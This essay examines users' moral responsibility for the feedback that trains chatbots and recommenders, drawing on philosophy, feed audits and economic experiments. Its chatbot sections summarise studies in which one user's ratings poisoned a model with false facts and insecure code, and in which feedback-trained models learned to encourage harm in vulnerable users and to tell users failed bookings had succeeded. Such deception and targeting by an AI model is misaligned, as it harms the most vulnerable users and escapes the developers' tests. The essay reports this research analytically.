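Some philosophers deny that a person's duties depend on her chance of being decisive. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither changes the outcome, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. If 520,000 of a million people knowingly rewarded a dangerous update, they might each be acting wrongly in this way, even though the update would have passed without almost 20,000 of them.

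Parfit's principle may apply to few users. When each person's contribution is imperceptible, his version covers only people who know what the group can achieve and believe that enough others will join in. Most people who press a thumbs-up are probably not thinking about a group at all. Parfit also changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) says "the mistake was mine" and denies that anyone ever needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

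Nefsky doubts that belonging to a group can answer the objection by itself. She uses a case of Parfit's in which ten thousand people near a desert can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, too little for him to feel. Someone might tell a doubtful donor that she should do her part, but if her pint is useless, it is hard to see how pouring it in counts as doing her part. Nefsky points out that if doing her part only means expressing concern, she could keep the water and hold up a sympathetic banner instead.

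Nefsky herself proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) observes that people sometimes think of their vote as real progress towards a result without supposing that it will decide anything. On Asker's account of the proposal, an act can help if, when the person acts, it is possible that the outcome will fail partly because too few people act in that way, and also possible that it will happen partly because enough people do. Asker contrasts this with passengers who bail out a sinking ship, unaware that infallible pumps will start just in time. Their bailing may be part of what saves the ship, but the pumps would have saved it anyway.

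On this view, Ana has a reason not to reward unearned praise as long as the release is undecided and ratings might affect it. If the developer gives ratings no weight, or has a test that is certain to block the flattering version, her restraint can't affect the outcome, just as the passengers' buckets couldn't. Even a forecast of 52% approval may leave the release undecided if enough users could still change their minds.

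It is harder to say how strong such a reason is. Nefsky criticises arguments from expected effects because they can leave people with reasons so weak that a little extra convenience outweighs them. Asker argues that Nefsky's own account doesn't supply strong enough reasons in every important case either, and so fails by her own standard. If the result will be the same whatever Ana does, a busy person may well ask the question in Fanciullo's title, *What Is the Point of Helping?*

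Nefsky's work on climate change may be more useful for thinking about rating habits. She compares Ms Lavish, who takes her SUV out for fun on most Sundays, with Ms Green, who hardly ever drives but occasionally goes hiking by car. If one of Green's trips produces the same emissions and enjoyment as one of Lavish's, anyone judging the trips by their expected effects must condemn both or neither. But most people would criticise Lavish and excuse Green. Nefsky therefore favours an imperfect obligation, which leaves people some freedom over when to fulfil it. A user with such an obligation could give an undeserved thumbs-up now and then without doing wrong, but would do wrong by rating hundreds of answers a month without reading them.

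### One user and a small model

Experiments on language models suggest that some ratings count for much more than others, whereas these arguments mostly treat all ratings as roughly equal, like votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested whether one ordinary user could change a model's answers to everyone. The user could write prompts and rate answers, but could not edit the answers or access the training data directly. The team trained small open models, with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on a mixture of this user's ratings and ordinary feedback.

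The main tests used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the hostile user. When that user tried to make a model accept invented facts about imaginary creatures, the model went from choosing the false statement on 5% of two-option questions to choosing it on between 51% and 65%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on that test would not have noticed anything wrong.

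The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With moderate amounts of corrupt data, it fell back on what it had learned before about the creatures and the news. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were corrupt, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Code was an exception. After training with the usual amount of corrupt data, the model wrote an insecure pattern in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen something a model already does than teach it a new fact. Success rates were also much lower with a second training method. The team could not test the safeguards of commercial chatbots.

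One person would rarely supply a tenth of a popular product's feedback. But when Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 corrupt examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. They also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the success of such attacks depends more on the number of corrupt examples in the training data than on their share. If the same is true of ratings, more users would not by themselves protect a chatbot from one determined person.

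This conflicts with the picture of a million voters, because those voters all answer the same question. In training, the attacker's ratings may be the only ones on an obscure topic. Hillel and colleagues think the corrupt examples all push the model in one direction, and ordinary feedback doesn't cancel them because most of it is about other things. The freelancers' unusual dash worked for a similar reason.

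Honest users may have uneven influence too. A thumbs-up for a flattering poem is one of a great many similar ratings, some of which contradict each other. But someone who asks about a rare disease, or writes in a language few other users speak, may supply much of the feedback the model learns from on that disease or in that language. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not study such users, but it suggests that the inefficacy objection is weakest where other people's ratings are scarce.

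### Ratings from a vulnerable few

A small group can also have a large effect if a model learns to treat its members differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users with problems such as drug use or violent urges. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior.

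Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from information about their character and give them what they wanted, while advising everyone else properly. It could earn high ratings from both groups by answering them differently, so the other 98% didn't protect the 2% as they would have in a majority vote.

The usual safeguards were unreliable. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the bad behaviour, but sometimes changed its form. For example, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter in place, it stopped doing this but began to talk people out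 of booking.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. The vulnerable users' descriptions also often made them sound gullible, though Williams and colleagues found the same targeting when they removed that hint. They note that an experiment on real people would be expensive and could be unethical, and they point to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. The GPT-4o update flattered people in general, so it provides little evidence about whether training on real ratings would lead a model to target a few users.

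If the result carries over to real users, Ana's ratings matter most to people who resemble her. By rewarding undeserved praise, she may help teach a chatbot to flatter others who write hopefully about risky plans, the people flattery can hurt most. Her contribution therefore matters more than a calculation across all users would suggest. The result gives much less support for blaming her, because the users in the experiment whose ratings taught the chatbot to do harm were also the ones it harmed, and they could not see that it was treating other people better.

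### Ordinary users and attackers

Deliberate attackers can hardly argue that one person's feedback makes no difference. Someone who submits hundreds of misleading ratings on one neglected topic expects them to change the model, and the MIT results suggest that they may.

An ordinary user, by contrast, would have to receive about 200,000 answers before she had given 200 hearts, at the rate Meta AI's users left them. Those hearts would also be spread over recipes, holidays and homework rather than aimed at one false claim. The MIT study therefore gives her little reason to worry about an occasional careless click, and it would be a mistake to tell every user that she alone can corrupt a chatbot.

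But whether her influence is large enough to matter also depends on what she would give up by being careful. Spending ten minutes checking an answer isn't justified if the expected benefit is worth only a minute of other people's time. Not pressing a button takes no time, so even a very small chance of misleading a stranger is a reason not to reward an answer she knows is false, unless she has some reason to reward it. Her case differs from that of Sinnott-Armstrong's driver, who gives up an enjoyable afternoon when he leaves the car at home.

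The pharmacist who notices a wrong dose has even more reason to withhold a thumbs-up. If the drug is rarely used, few other people will rate answers about it, and fewer will recognise the mistake. She can't know whether her thumbs-up would affect the next version, but she knows the mistake could harm a patient if it did.

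## Can users change what a recommender shows?

Recommender systems respond to users more visibly than chatbots do, because a person's behaviour affects her own feed first, sometimes within minutes. This lets researchers test how much control users have. A user who cannot change even her own feed has little reason to think she can improve anyone else's.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

The most careful test so far is probably the 2026 audit of TikTok's main feed by Kaplan and colleagues, which used sock puppets, accounts that researchers control and make behave in set ways. Such audits often compare accounts with slightly different pasts, so a difference between their feeds may have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Kaplan's team dealt with this by cloning accounts. They recorded the data that one account's app sent to TikTok while it played videos, altered the data so that it seemed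 to come from a new account, and sent it again. TikTok then personalised the new account's feed as if that account had watched the same videos. When the team cloned one account four times, the clones' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's, and far more than the feeds of other new accounts.

Each run of the experiment had three phases of 200 videos. In the first, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its main feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. ChatGPT classified videos as on or off topic from their descriptions and hashtags, matching human raters' judgments about 95% of the time. Cooking and betting each made up 44.5% of the 200 videos, and fitness 38%. On comparison accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other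 two topics 1.5% each.

In the second phase, the team cloned these accounts. Some clones skipped every video about the topic, while others marked each one "Not Interested". A first test on cooking alone used two accounts for each behaviour, so each result covers 400 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that used the button. The last figure was not statistically distinguishable from the share of cooking videos shown to an account that had never shown an interest in cooking.

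The full experiment repeated the process five times for each topic, with new accounts each time. Skipping and the button both reduced the unwanted videos, and the button worked significantly better in ten of the fifteen runs. The button may be more effective than these results suggest, because the accounts that used it watched each video before rejecting it. The rejection had to outweigh a sign of interest that the skipping accounts never gave.

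In the third phase, half of the clones kept rejecting the topic and the other half went back to watching it. The team counted a relapse when an account that had resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin that was still rejecting it.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
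| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In the audit of TikTok's "Not Interested" button, the accounts where rejected topics returned had stopped pressing the button and started watching those topics in full again. This shows that new viewing can outweigh old rejections, not that rejections expire on their own. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reported that rejected topics may reappear within minutes once users stop pressing the button, which makes its effect sound shorter-lived than the audit showed.

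Whether a relapse is a fault depends on what the viewer wants. A man who got bored with cooking videos and later became curious again would want his feed to respond. A woman trying to stop gambling would not, because she pressed the button partly to protect herself on days when she is tempted. The two look the same in TikTok's data, because each rejected a topic and is now watching it. Betting returned least often, which is encouraging, but with only five runs per topic, the differences between topics could easily be due to chance.

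Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would get the same results. Their accounts focused on one topic, did not switch to a new one, and never liked, shared or followed anything. They also rejected videos more persistently than most people would. Even a statistically clear reduction can be too small for some users. Someone recovering from an eating disorder, for example, may want to see no extreme dieting videos at all, and would still find a feed with half as many distressing.

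### Volunteers and bots on YouTube

Two earlier studies tested similar controls on YouTube at about the same time and reached very different conclusions. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* summarises a 2022 experiment by Ricks and McCrosky with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. Pressing the button triggered one of YouTube's own controls in four of the groups and sent YouTube nothing in the fifth, which served as a baseline.

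The researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements assessed the rest. In the baseline group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad. YouTube's most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of bad recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

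In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used 139 sock puppets. In August 2022, each one watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics. It then used a single method 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers compared the top ten recommendations before and after. On the homepage, "Not interested" worked best, cutting the topic's share by 88% on average. The researchers also surveyed American adults about the same controls.

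| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented, volunteers | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage, bots | Adults who knew of it | Users' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones | 94% | 2.5 |

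When bots only refreshed the homepage, the topic's share did not change significantly and, if anything, rose slightly. Never clicking on recommended content, as Gawdat advises, would therefore probably not clear an unwanted topic from YouTube by itself.

YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" control prevents 43% of bad recommendations, so Mozilla goes too far when it says people are right to feel that YouTube's controls don't change their recommendations at all. But people might not notice the difference. If each control's percentage reduction applied to the baseline rate, a thousand recommendations would include 23 bad ones without feedback, about 20 with "Not interested" and about 13 with "Don't recommend channel". These figures are rough, because the percentages come from pairs that the researchers had selected as likely to be similar. In Mozilla's survey, 39.3% of respondents saw no change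 after using the controls and another 23% had mixed results, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

### How both studies could be right

The bots repeated one action up to 40 times against one topic, whereas a volunteer might reject a single horror clip. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each press of "Not interested" removed 5% of the remaining videos on a topic. One press would be almost impossible to notice, but 40 would remove 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A button could therefore seem useless to an occasional user and still work very well for a persistent one.

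Other things the volunteers did could also have cancelled the effect. Liu and colleagues point out that volunteers may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected, or used YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. The TikTok relapses show how much renewed watching can matter. Volunteers may also have had years of viewing history, while each bot had watched 40 videos and finished its whole run in less than six hours. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) followed its accounts for much longer, but still for only 15 days.

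The two teams also measured different outcomes. Mozilla looked for videos similar to one rejected video, and Liu and colleagues looked for anything from channels on a broad topic. Mozilla's measure should favour a button that blocks a channel, since a channel's videos tend to resemble each other. This can't be the whole explanation, because "Don't recommend channel" also did best when Mozilla compared only videos from different channels. Similarity is also partly a matter of opinion. In one of Mozilla's examples of a bad recommendation, a viewer rejected a Fox News segment about Justin Trudeau and was then recommended another about transgender people. The viewer might have objected to the presenter, the channel or just the subject.

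Mozilla assigned participants to buttons at random, so its comparison between buttons is trustworthy for the people who took part, but volunteers who join a campaign about bad recommendations may be unusually annoyed by such recommendations. The bot results come from small samples, with five bots for each combination of topic and method and ten homepage recommendations per bot. For example, when "Not interested" reduced alt-right videos from 18% to zero, the drop was nine videos out of fifty.

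The survey gives some support to Mozilla's account of everyday use. People who had tried the controls rated "Don't recommend channel" highest and removing videos from their history second, the same order as in Mozilla's experiment. The bots add an estimate of what a determined user could achieve if she did not undo her own work.

### Watching something else

Users can also change their feeds just by watching different videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested this with viewing records from a panel of almost 88,000 Americans. They had bots copy the histories of 44 heavy viewers of far-right channels for either 30 or 120 videos, then switch to the history of someone who watched moderate news.

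Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar (the list beside the playing video) after about 30 moderate videos, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a long history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, could not change the sidebar significantly with any of their methods, probably because their bots always returned to the same video on the unwanted topic before recording what appeared beside it. The sidebar seems to depend mostly on what is playing. A user who wants different suggestions there would do better to stop watching the topic, while the buttons are more useful on the homepage.

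In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested what people would have seen if they had followed YouTube's recommendations. For each person, four bots played the first 60 videos in that person's viewing history. One bot then continued through the history, while the other three chose among the recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top one. These three ended up with less partisan videos than the first, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right material. The researchers concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its system in 2019, people's viewing has mostly reflected their own preferences.

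This is some of the best evidence for holding adults responsible for what they watch, but it has limits. The histories came from desktop computers, and the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days. The method also attributes to preference anything that leads a person to watch more partisan videos than the bots did. That could include habits she formed through years of earlier recommendations, so the experiment can't show where her preferences came from.

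Users can steer a recommender towards harmful material as well as away from it. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learned by trial and error which TikTok videos to like and which to skip in order to get more of a chosen kind. TikTok showed it twice as much negative mental health content as in a comparison run. The program was pursuing a goal its designers had set, but a teenager who likes sad videos because they describe how she feels could send similar signals without wanting a sadder feed.

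### New controls and old findings

Advice about how to train a feed may not stay true for long. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits. One, from 2022, had found that following a creator influenced the feed most. In early 2025, watching had the strongest effect, especially when an account watched for longer or replayed a video. The test itself may explain part of this change. Records that the team obtained from TikTok under European privacy law suggested that the system had sometimes ignored likes and follows from their accounts, and the follow button did not seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary users. Kaplan's team avoided the website problem by using the mobile app, where their button presses clearly had an effect.

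Developers also keep changing the systems. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, states that the system's models and input signals "change frequently". A user who learned in 2022 that one button worked best cannot tell whether it still does.

Some newer controls let people state what they want in advance instead of rejecting videos one at a time. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users the topics that the system has inferred from their activity and lets them edit the list. Social Media Today reports that Instagram first tested the feature on its short videos in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and then announced it for the main feed. TikTok has a similar tool, "Manage Topics", as well as keyword filters. Users can list up to 200 words to filter, and an AI system also looks for synonyms and slang, according to ETCentric's *TikTok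 Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content*.

These tools could let a user reject upsetting videos before YouTube shows them to her. Liu and colleagues noticed that the older buttons only let her do so afterward. The tools may also suit people who don't want to spend weeks correcting a feed. But Social Media Today expects few people to use Instagram's manual controls, despite the demand for them, and there is still little independent evidence that they work.

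Gauthier (2026), in *Curating your Feed*, registered a trial with between 1,000 and 5,000 American Instagram users aged 18 to 35, which is under way and due to run until the end of 2027. Researchers show a randomly chosen half how to use two of Instagram's built-in tools, then compare the groups about six weeks later on the content they see, their well-being and their political attitudes. They plan to estimate both the effect of being shown the tools, whether or not people use them, and the effect on those who take up the suggestion. The first estimate will matter more to a regulator, because even a control that works perfectly will do little for most people if hardly anyone uses it.

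### Acting for the algorithm

Many people already try to steer their feeds without any special tools. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish a naive user, who responds only to the item in front of her, from a strategic one, who also considers what the system will recommend next. Their example is a woman who enjoys a cat video but expects that watching it will fill her feed with cats. Suppose watching it is worth 1 point to her and skipping it 0. If she watches, the next ten videos will be about cats and worth 0.5 points each. If she skips, they will be varied and worth 0.8 each. Watching brings her 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 points, and skipping brings her 10 × 0.8 = 8. A strategic user therefore skips a video she would have enjoyed.

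To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. The player chose songs at random, so participants' behaviour could not affect what they heard during the listening sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes and the second gave 6.4, though the music came from the same pool. People over 35 adapted too. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they tried to steer recommendations in everyday life. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of them.

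The experiment also varied what participants thought their feedback was for. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the researchers told the rest that the study was about what music people in general like. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. People evidently work harder at training a system when they expect to benefit, as the collective action problem predicts. But this is weak evidence that they don't care about other listeners, because the researchers didn't tell the second group that strangers would receive recommendations based on their answers.

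Strategic behaviour can also make a user's data misleading for everyone else. When the woman skips the cat video to improve her own feed, a system that treats skipping as dislike records that a cat lover disliked it, and may then show it to fewer people like her. It would be harsh to blame her, because she did not reward anything false or dangerous, and the developer chose to treat a skip as a dislike. Cen and colleagues warn platforms that they will misread their users if they ignore this kind of behaviour.

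### Other people's feeds

All these audits measured effects only on the accounts that sent the signals, and the researchers mostly tried to keep effects on anyone else small. Kaplan's accounts never liked, commented or followed, partly for that reason. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their bots might make a topic slightly more popular on YouTube or reduce the advertising income of a channel the bots disliked. They expected these effects to be tiny because the bots made at most three negative clicks on any video and later undid them, though they could not undo the views.

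An outsider would find it very hard to measure how one user affects what strangers see. Even two accounts with identical histories receive somewhat different videos, and one user's influence on another person's feed is probably much smaller than that random variation. A developer could measure it better by training two versions of its recommender, one with the user's data and one without, and comparing what they show other people.

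A large effect on a user's own feed also doesn't show that the user has a large effect on other people's feeds. Pressing "Not Interested" might only filter that user's recommendations, or it might also make the system less likely to recommend the video to similar viewers. Kaplan's audit would have produced the same numbers in either case. Some influence probably spreads to other users, as the design of ByteDance's Monolith and the simulated playlist campaigns suggest, but neither shows how much one person's clicks affect what someone else sees.

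De Kai's advice to click on contrasting perspectives is therefore sound for readers who want more variety in their own feed, but the audits provide no evidence that following it educates AI for other people's benefit.

### The effort it takes

An adult who knows about TikTok's button can change her feed without much effort. In the first cooking test, the accounts that used it received 19 cooking videos out of 400, so each pressed it only about ten times in 200 videos. Keeping a topic away takes more self-control, because she also has to avoid watching it when it turns up again.

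Many people don't know they have this control. On TikTok, the button appears only after a long press or inside the Share menu. Liu and colleagues estimated that 44% of adult YouTube users in the United States had never heard of "Not interested", and that about 65% had never heard of "Don't recommend channel", the control users rate highest. It is unfair to blame people for not using a control that the developer has hidden.

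Developers could solve much of this problem themselves. Mozilla found that volunteers with its one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers left out the most active users, which lowered the rates to 50 and 23. Volunteers with the button did not watch less, so YouTube would probably lose little by making its own controls easier to find.

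Adults who know the controls and can use them easily bear some responsibility for their own feeds. Usually this is just a matter of looking after themselves, but it becomes a duty to others when they can foresee that others will see the same feed. For example, a father who has watched betting videos for months could clear most of them from his feed before handing his phone to his ten-year-old, or give the child something else to watch.

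The same control is a much weaker reason to blame a user who is struggling with what she watches. If a woman with a gambling problem has rejected betting videos for a month and then watches one on a bad night, she has some responsibility for watching it. But TikTok decides how much that one viewing counts against a month of rejections. It could let her block the topic until she chooses to lift the block, and keep the ordinary button for people who are just tired of cooking videos.

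## How people behave when they know they are training an AI

Advice to users about teaching AI systems usually assumes that people will teach better once they know they are teaching. De Kai, for example, hopes that readers who see themselves as role models for AI will start to act like role models. If he is wrong, users might have a duty that hardly anyone would fulfil, and developers would be unwise to rely on it. Psychologists and economists have tested the assumption with small bargaining games that measure how much money people will give up to influence what a machine learns.

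### Turning down money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, possibly because low offers make them angry enough to punish the proposer at their own expense.

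In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) found that people who were told their answers would train an AI rejected unfair offers significantly more often than a control group, but accepted fair ones about as often. The 213 participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, with offers from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted offers up to $3 as unfair. About half of the participants learned that they would face the AI they were training in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of the training in every round. An icon labelled half of the proposals as coming from an AI and half as coming from another participant, which made no significant difference to the answers.

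These participants may simply have rejected unfair offers to earn more later. An AI trained on rejections would presumably offer more next time, and the researchers had promised to triple the bonus rate in the later session. A second experiment, with more than 330 people, therefore added a group who knew that other participants would meet the AI they trained but they never would. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups did so clearly more often than the control group. Both also rejected more $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, the results were much the same when participants believed that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

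Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same pattern in five experiments of roughly 200 to 300 people each. They also invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers, so the researchers concluded that these participants had formed a habit. This is the most encouraging result for De Kai, because it suggests that training an AI can change how people behave even when no AI is learning from them.

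It is less clear that the participants taught the AI something better. Each rejection taught it about fairness but left both players with none of the $10 they could have shared. Treiman and colleagues also point out that, outside such games, people disagree about what is fair. Some would give a kidney to the patient who has waited longest, and others to the one who needs it most urgently. People who are told they are teaching an AI may therefore teach it their own values more firmly, whatever those values are. Tay's attackers knew that it was learning from them, and they taught it abuse. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Treiman called her participants' apparent motives encouraging but added that other people "might have different agendas."

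### Small costs and quick reactions

Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. Their bonus was 5% of what they won in a single round, which the researchers drew at random, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if they drew that round and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. Such small stakes make the experiments weak evidence of generosity, but this matters less for chatbot ratings, because users lose nothing by withholding an undeserved thumbs-up.

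The webcam picture is another weakness because only people who were training an AI saw it, and a picture of a camera may make people feel watched. That feeling alone could lead them to act on principle, whether or not they cared what the AI learned.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes three later experiments that tested whether people who train an AI are following a plan. This time the AI would learn how to respond to proposals, and either the participant or other people would make proposals to it in a later session. Participants who would make the later proposals themselves had a selfish reason to accept low offers, because they would get some money now and could later keep most of the pot by making low offers to an AI that had learned to accept them. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they relied more on intuition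 than on calculation. Kool had already told Washington University in St. Louis that participants in the 2024 experiments might not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the training might just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Intuition can be good enough when the right lesson is obvious. A responder who gets a stingy offer rejects it out of anger, and her rejection also teaches the AI what she would want it to learn. Flattery is harder because when a chatbot praises Ana's business plans, her first reaction is pleasure, which she would have to overrule to teach the chatbot honesty. An experiment on unfair offers can't show whether people would do this.

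### Sharing the teaching

The instructions that Treiman and colleagues describe do not mention anyone else training the AI, so participants may well have thought it would learn mainly from them. But a ChatGPT user knows she is one of a great many. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) tested what happens when people know their share of the training is small. Pivotality is the degree to which an outcome depends on one person's choice.

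The study used dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide points, worth real money, and the other must accept the division. The players were students in Frankfurt, who first earned the points by completing tedious tasks. Each dictator then chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points with the same receiver. One option, labelled selfish in the study, always gave the dictator at least as many points as the other. One of the 30 choices, drawn at random, was paid out. All 30 were also used to train an algorithm, which made a 31st choice in the dictator's place. That choice determined about half of what the players earned.

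Everyone knew this in advance. The groups differed in how much of the algorithm's training data each dictator supplied, and for whom:

| Training data each dictator supplied | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, games with a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, for her own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Half of it, for her own pair and one other | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
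| 1% of it, for her own pair | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| All of it, for another pair only | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |

The last column covers only games in which one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the receiver. In these games, dictators who supplied all the data for their own pair chose the generous option about a third of the time, compared with a fifth of the time for those who shared the training.

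The team also estimated the weight, w, that dictators gave to the receiver's points when they themselves were ahead. They assumed that a dictator tries to maximise (1 − w) × her own points + w × the receiver's points, so she will give up one point only if the receiver gains more than (1 − w)/w points. For dictators who supplied all the data for their own pair, w was 0.39, so they would give up a point if the receiver gained just over 1.5 points. For the groups that shared the training, w was about 0.25, so the receiver had to gain about three points.

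Dictators who supplied 1% of the data had almost no influence over their own later earnings, so they may have taken more in the first 30 games to make up for it, rather than because they felt less responsible. To check this, the researchers included the group that trained an algorithm for another pair. These dictators had no influence over their own later earnings either, but they fully controlled what the algorithm did to two strangers, and they chose about as generously as people who were training it for themselves. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025), who published the study in the *European Economic Review*, conclude that Big Data reduces people's sense of responsibility and "serves as an excuse for selfish behavior."

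Supplying half of the data had about the same effect as supplying 1%. This is hard to justify by the size of the consequences. A dictator in the half-share group had half the influence over two pairs, which is not much less than full influence over one. It seems that having one partner was enough to make people feel less responsible.

These results come from only 127 dictators, whose most common field of study was economics. The main differences in selfish choices were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.045, but the evidence weakened when the team adjusted for age, gender and field of study. Groups of about 30 are also too small to show that two of them behave alike. If people who trained an algorithm for strangers were ten percentage points more selfish in games with a conflict of interest than those who trained it for themselves, the study might easily have missed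 it.

Dictators also tended to be more selfish if they thought others were. The team asked three of the groups to predict what an algorithm trained by other dictators would choose in three test games. Each additional selfish choice a dictator predicted was associated with a rise of about nine percentage points in the share of her own choices that were selfish. People may copy what they believe others do, or selfish people may expect others to be selfish. The link was weaker and not significant among dictators who supplied 1% of the data, perhaps because people who know their choices have little effect don't need other people's behaviour as an excuse.

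### Effects on people who come later

What users teach a chatbot mostly affects people who use later versions of it. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, a companion to the first experiment. Dictators who knew that their choices would also train an algorithm for a future pair of participants behaved no differently from those whose choices affected only their own pair. Giving them a financial stake in the future pair's earnings made no difference either. They became fairer only when they had such a stake and also faced a 50% chance that it would depend on the future receiver's earnings instead of the future dictator's. The team based this condition on John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own position in it.

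This counts against the hope that explaining the consequences will be enough. The dictators knew that they were affecting strangers, so they met the knowledge condition for blame, but knowing it didn't change what they did. One explanation is that they may already have been as careful as they were going to be, because each knew that she alone was training an algorithm that would affect her receiver. Adding two more people to those affected would then make little difference.

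The result also suggests that appealing to users' self-interest might work better than asking them to think of strangers. Someone who rewards a chatbot for flattery could be reminded that she may later use a version that flatters her when she badly needs an honest answer, although her ratings would be only a tiny part of the reason for the flattery.

### One teacher or one of millions

Treiman and colleagues compared people who were told they were training an AI with people who were told nothing about training. Klockmann and colleagues told everyone about the training, so their study can't show whether the dictators would have behaved differently if no algorithm had been learning from them. The findings are consistent if people take more care when they think a machine is learning from them in particular, and less when they think they are one source among many. Neither team tested this directly.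 Doing so would mean repeating the ultimatum game with some participants told that they supply only a small part of the training data.

Those who hold users responsible can argue that appeals to responsibility work. People gave up a small amount of money to teach an AI that only strangers would use, and the habit lasted. Klockmann and colleagues recommend making individual responsibility "explicit and salient" for people whose behaviour trains algorithms. They compare training to an election, in which every vote counts even though each voter may feel powerless.

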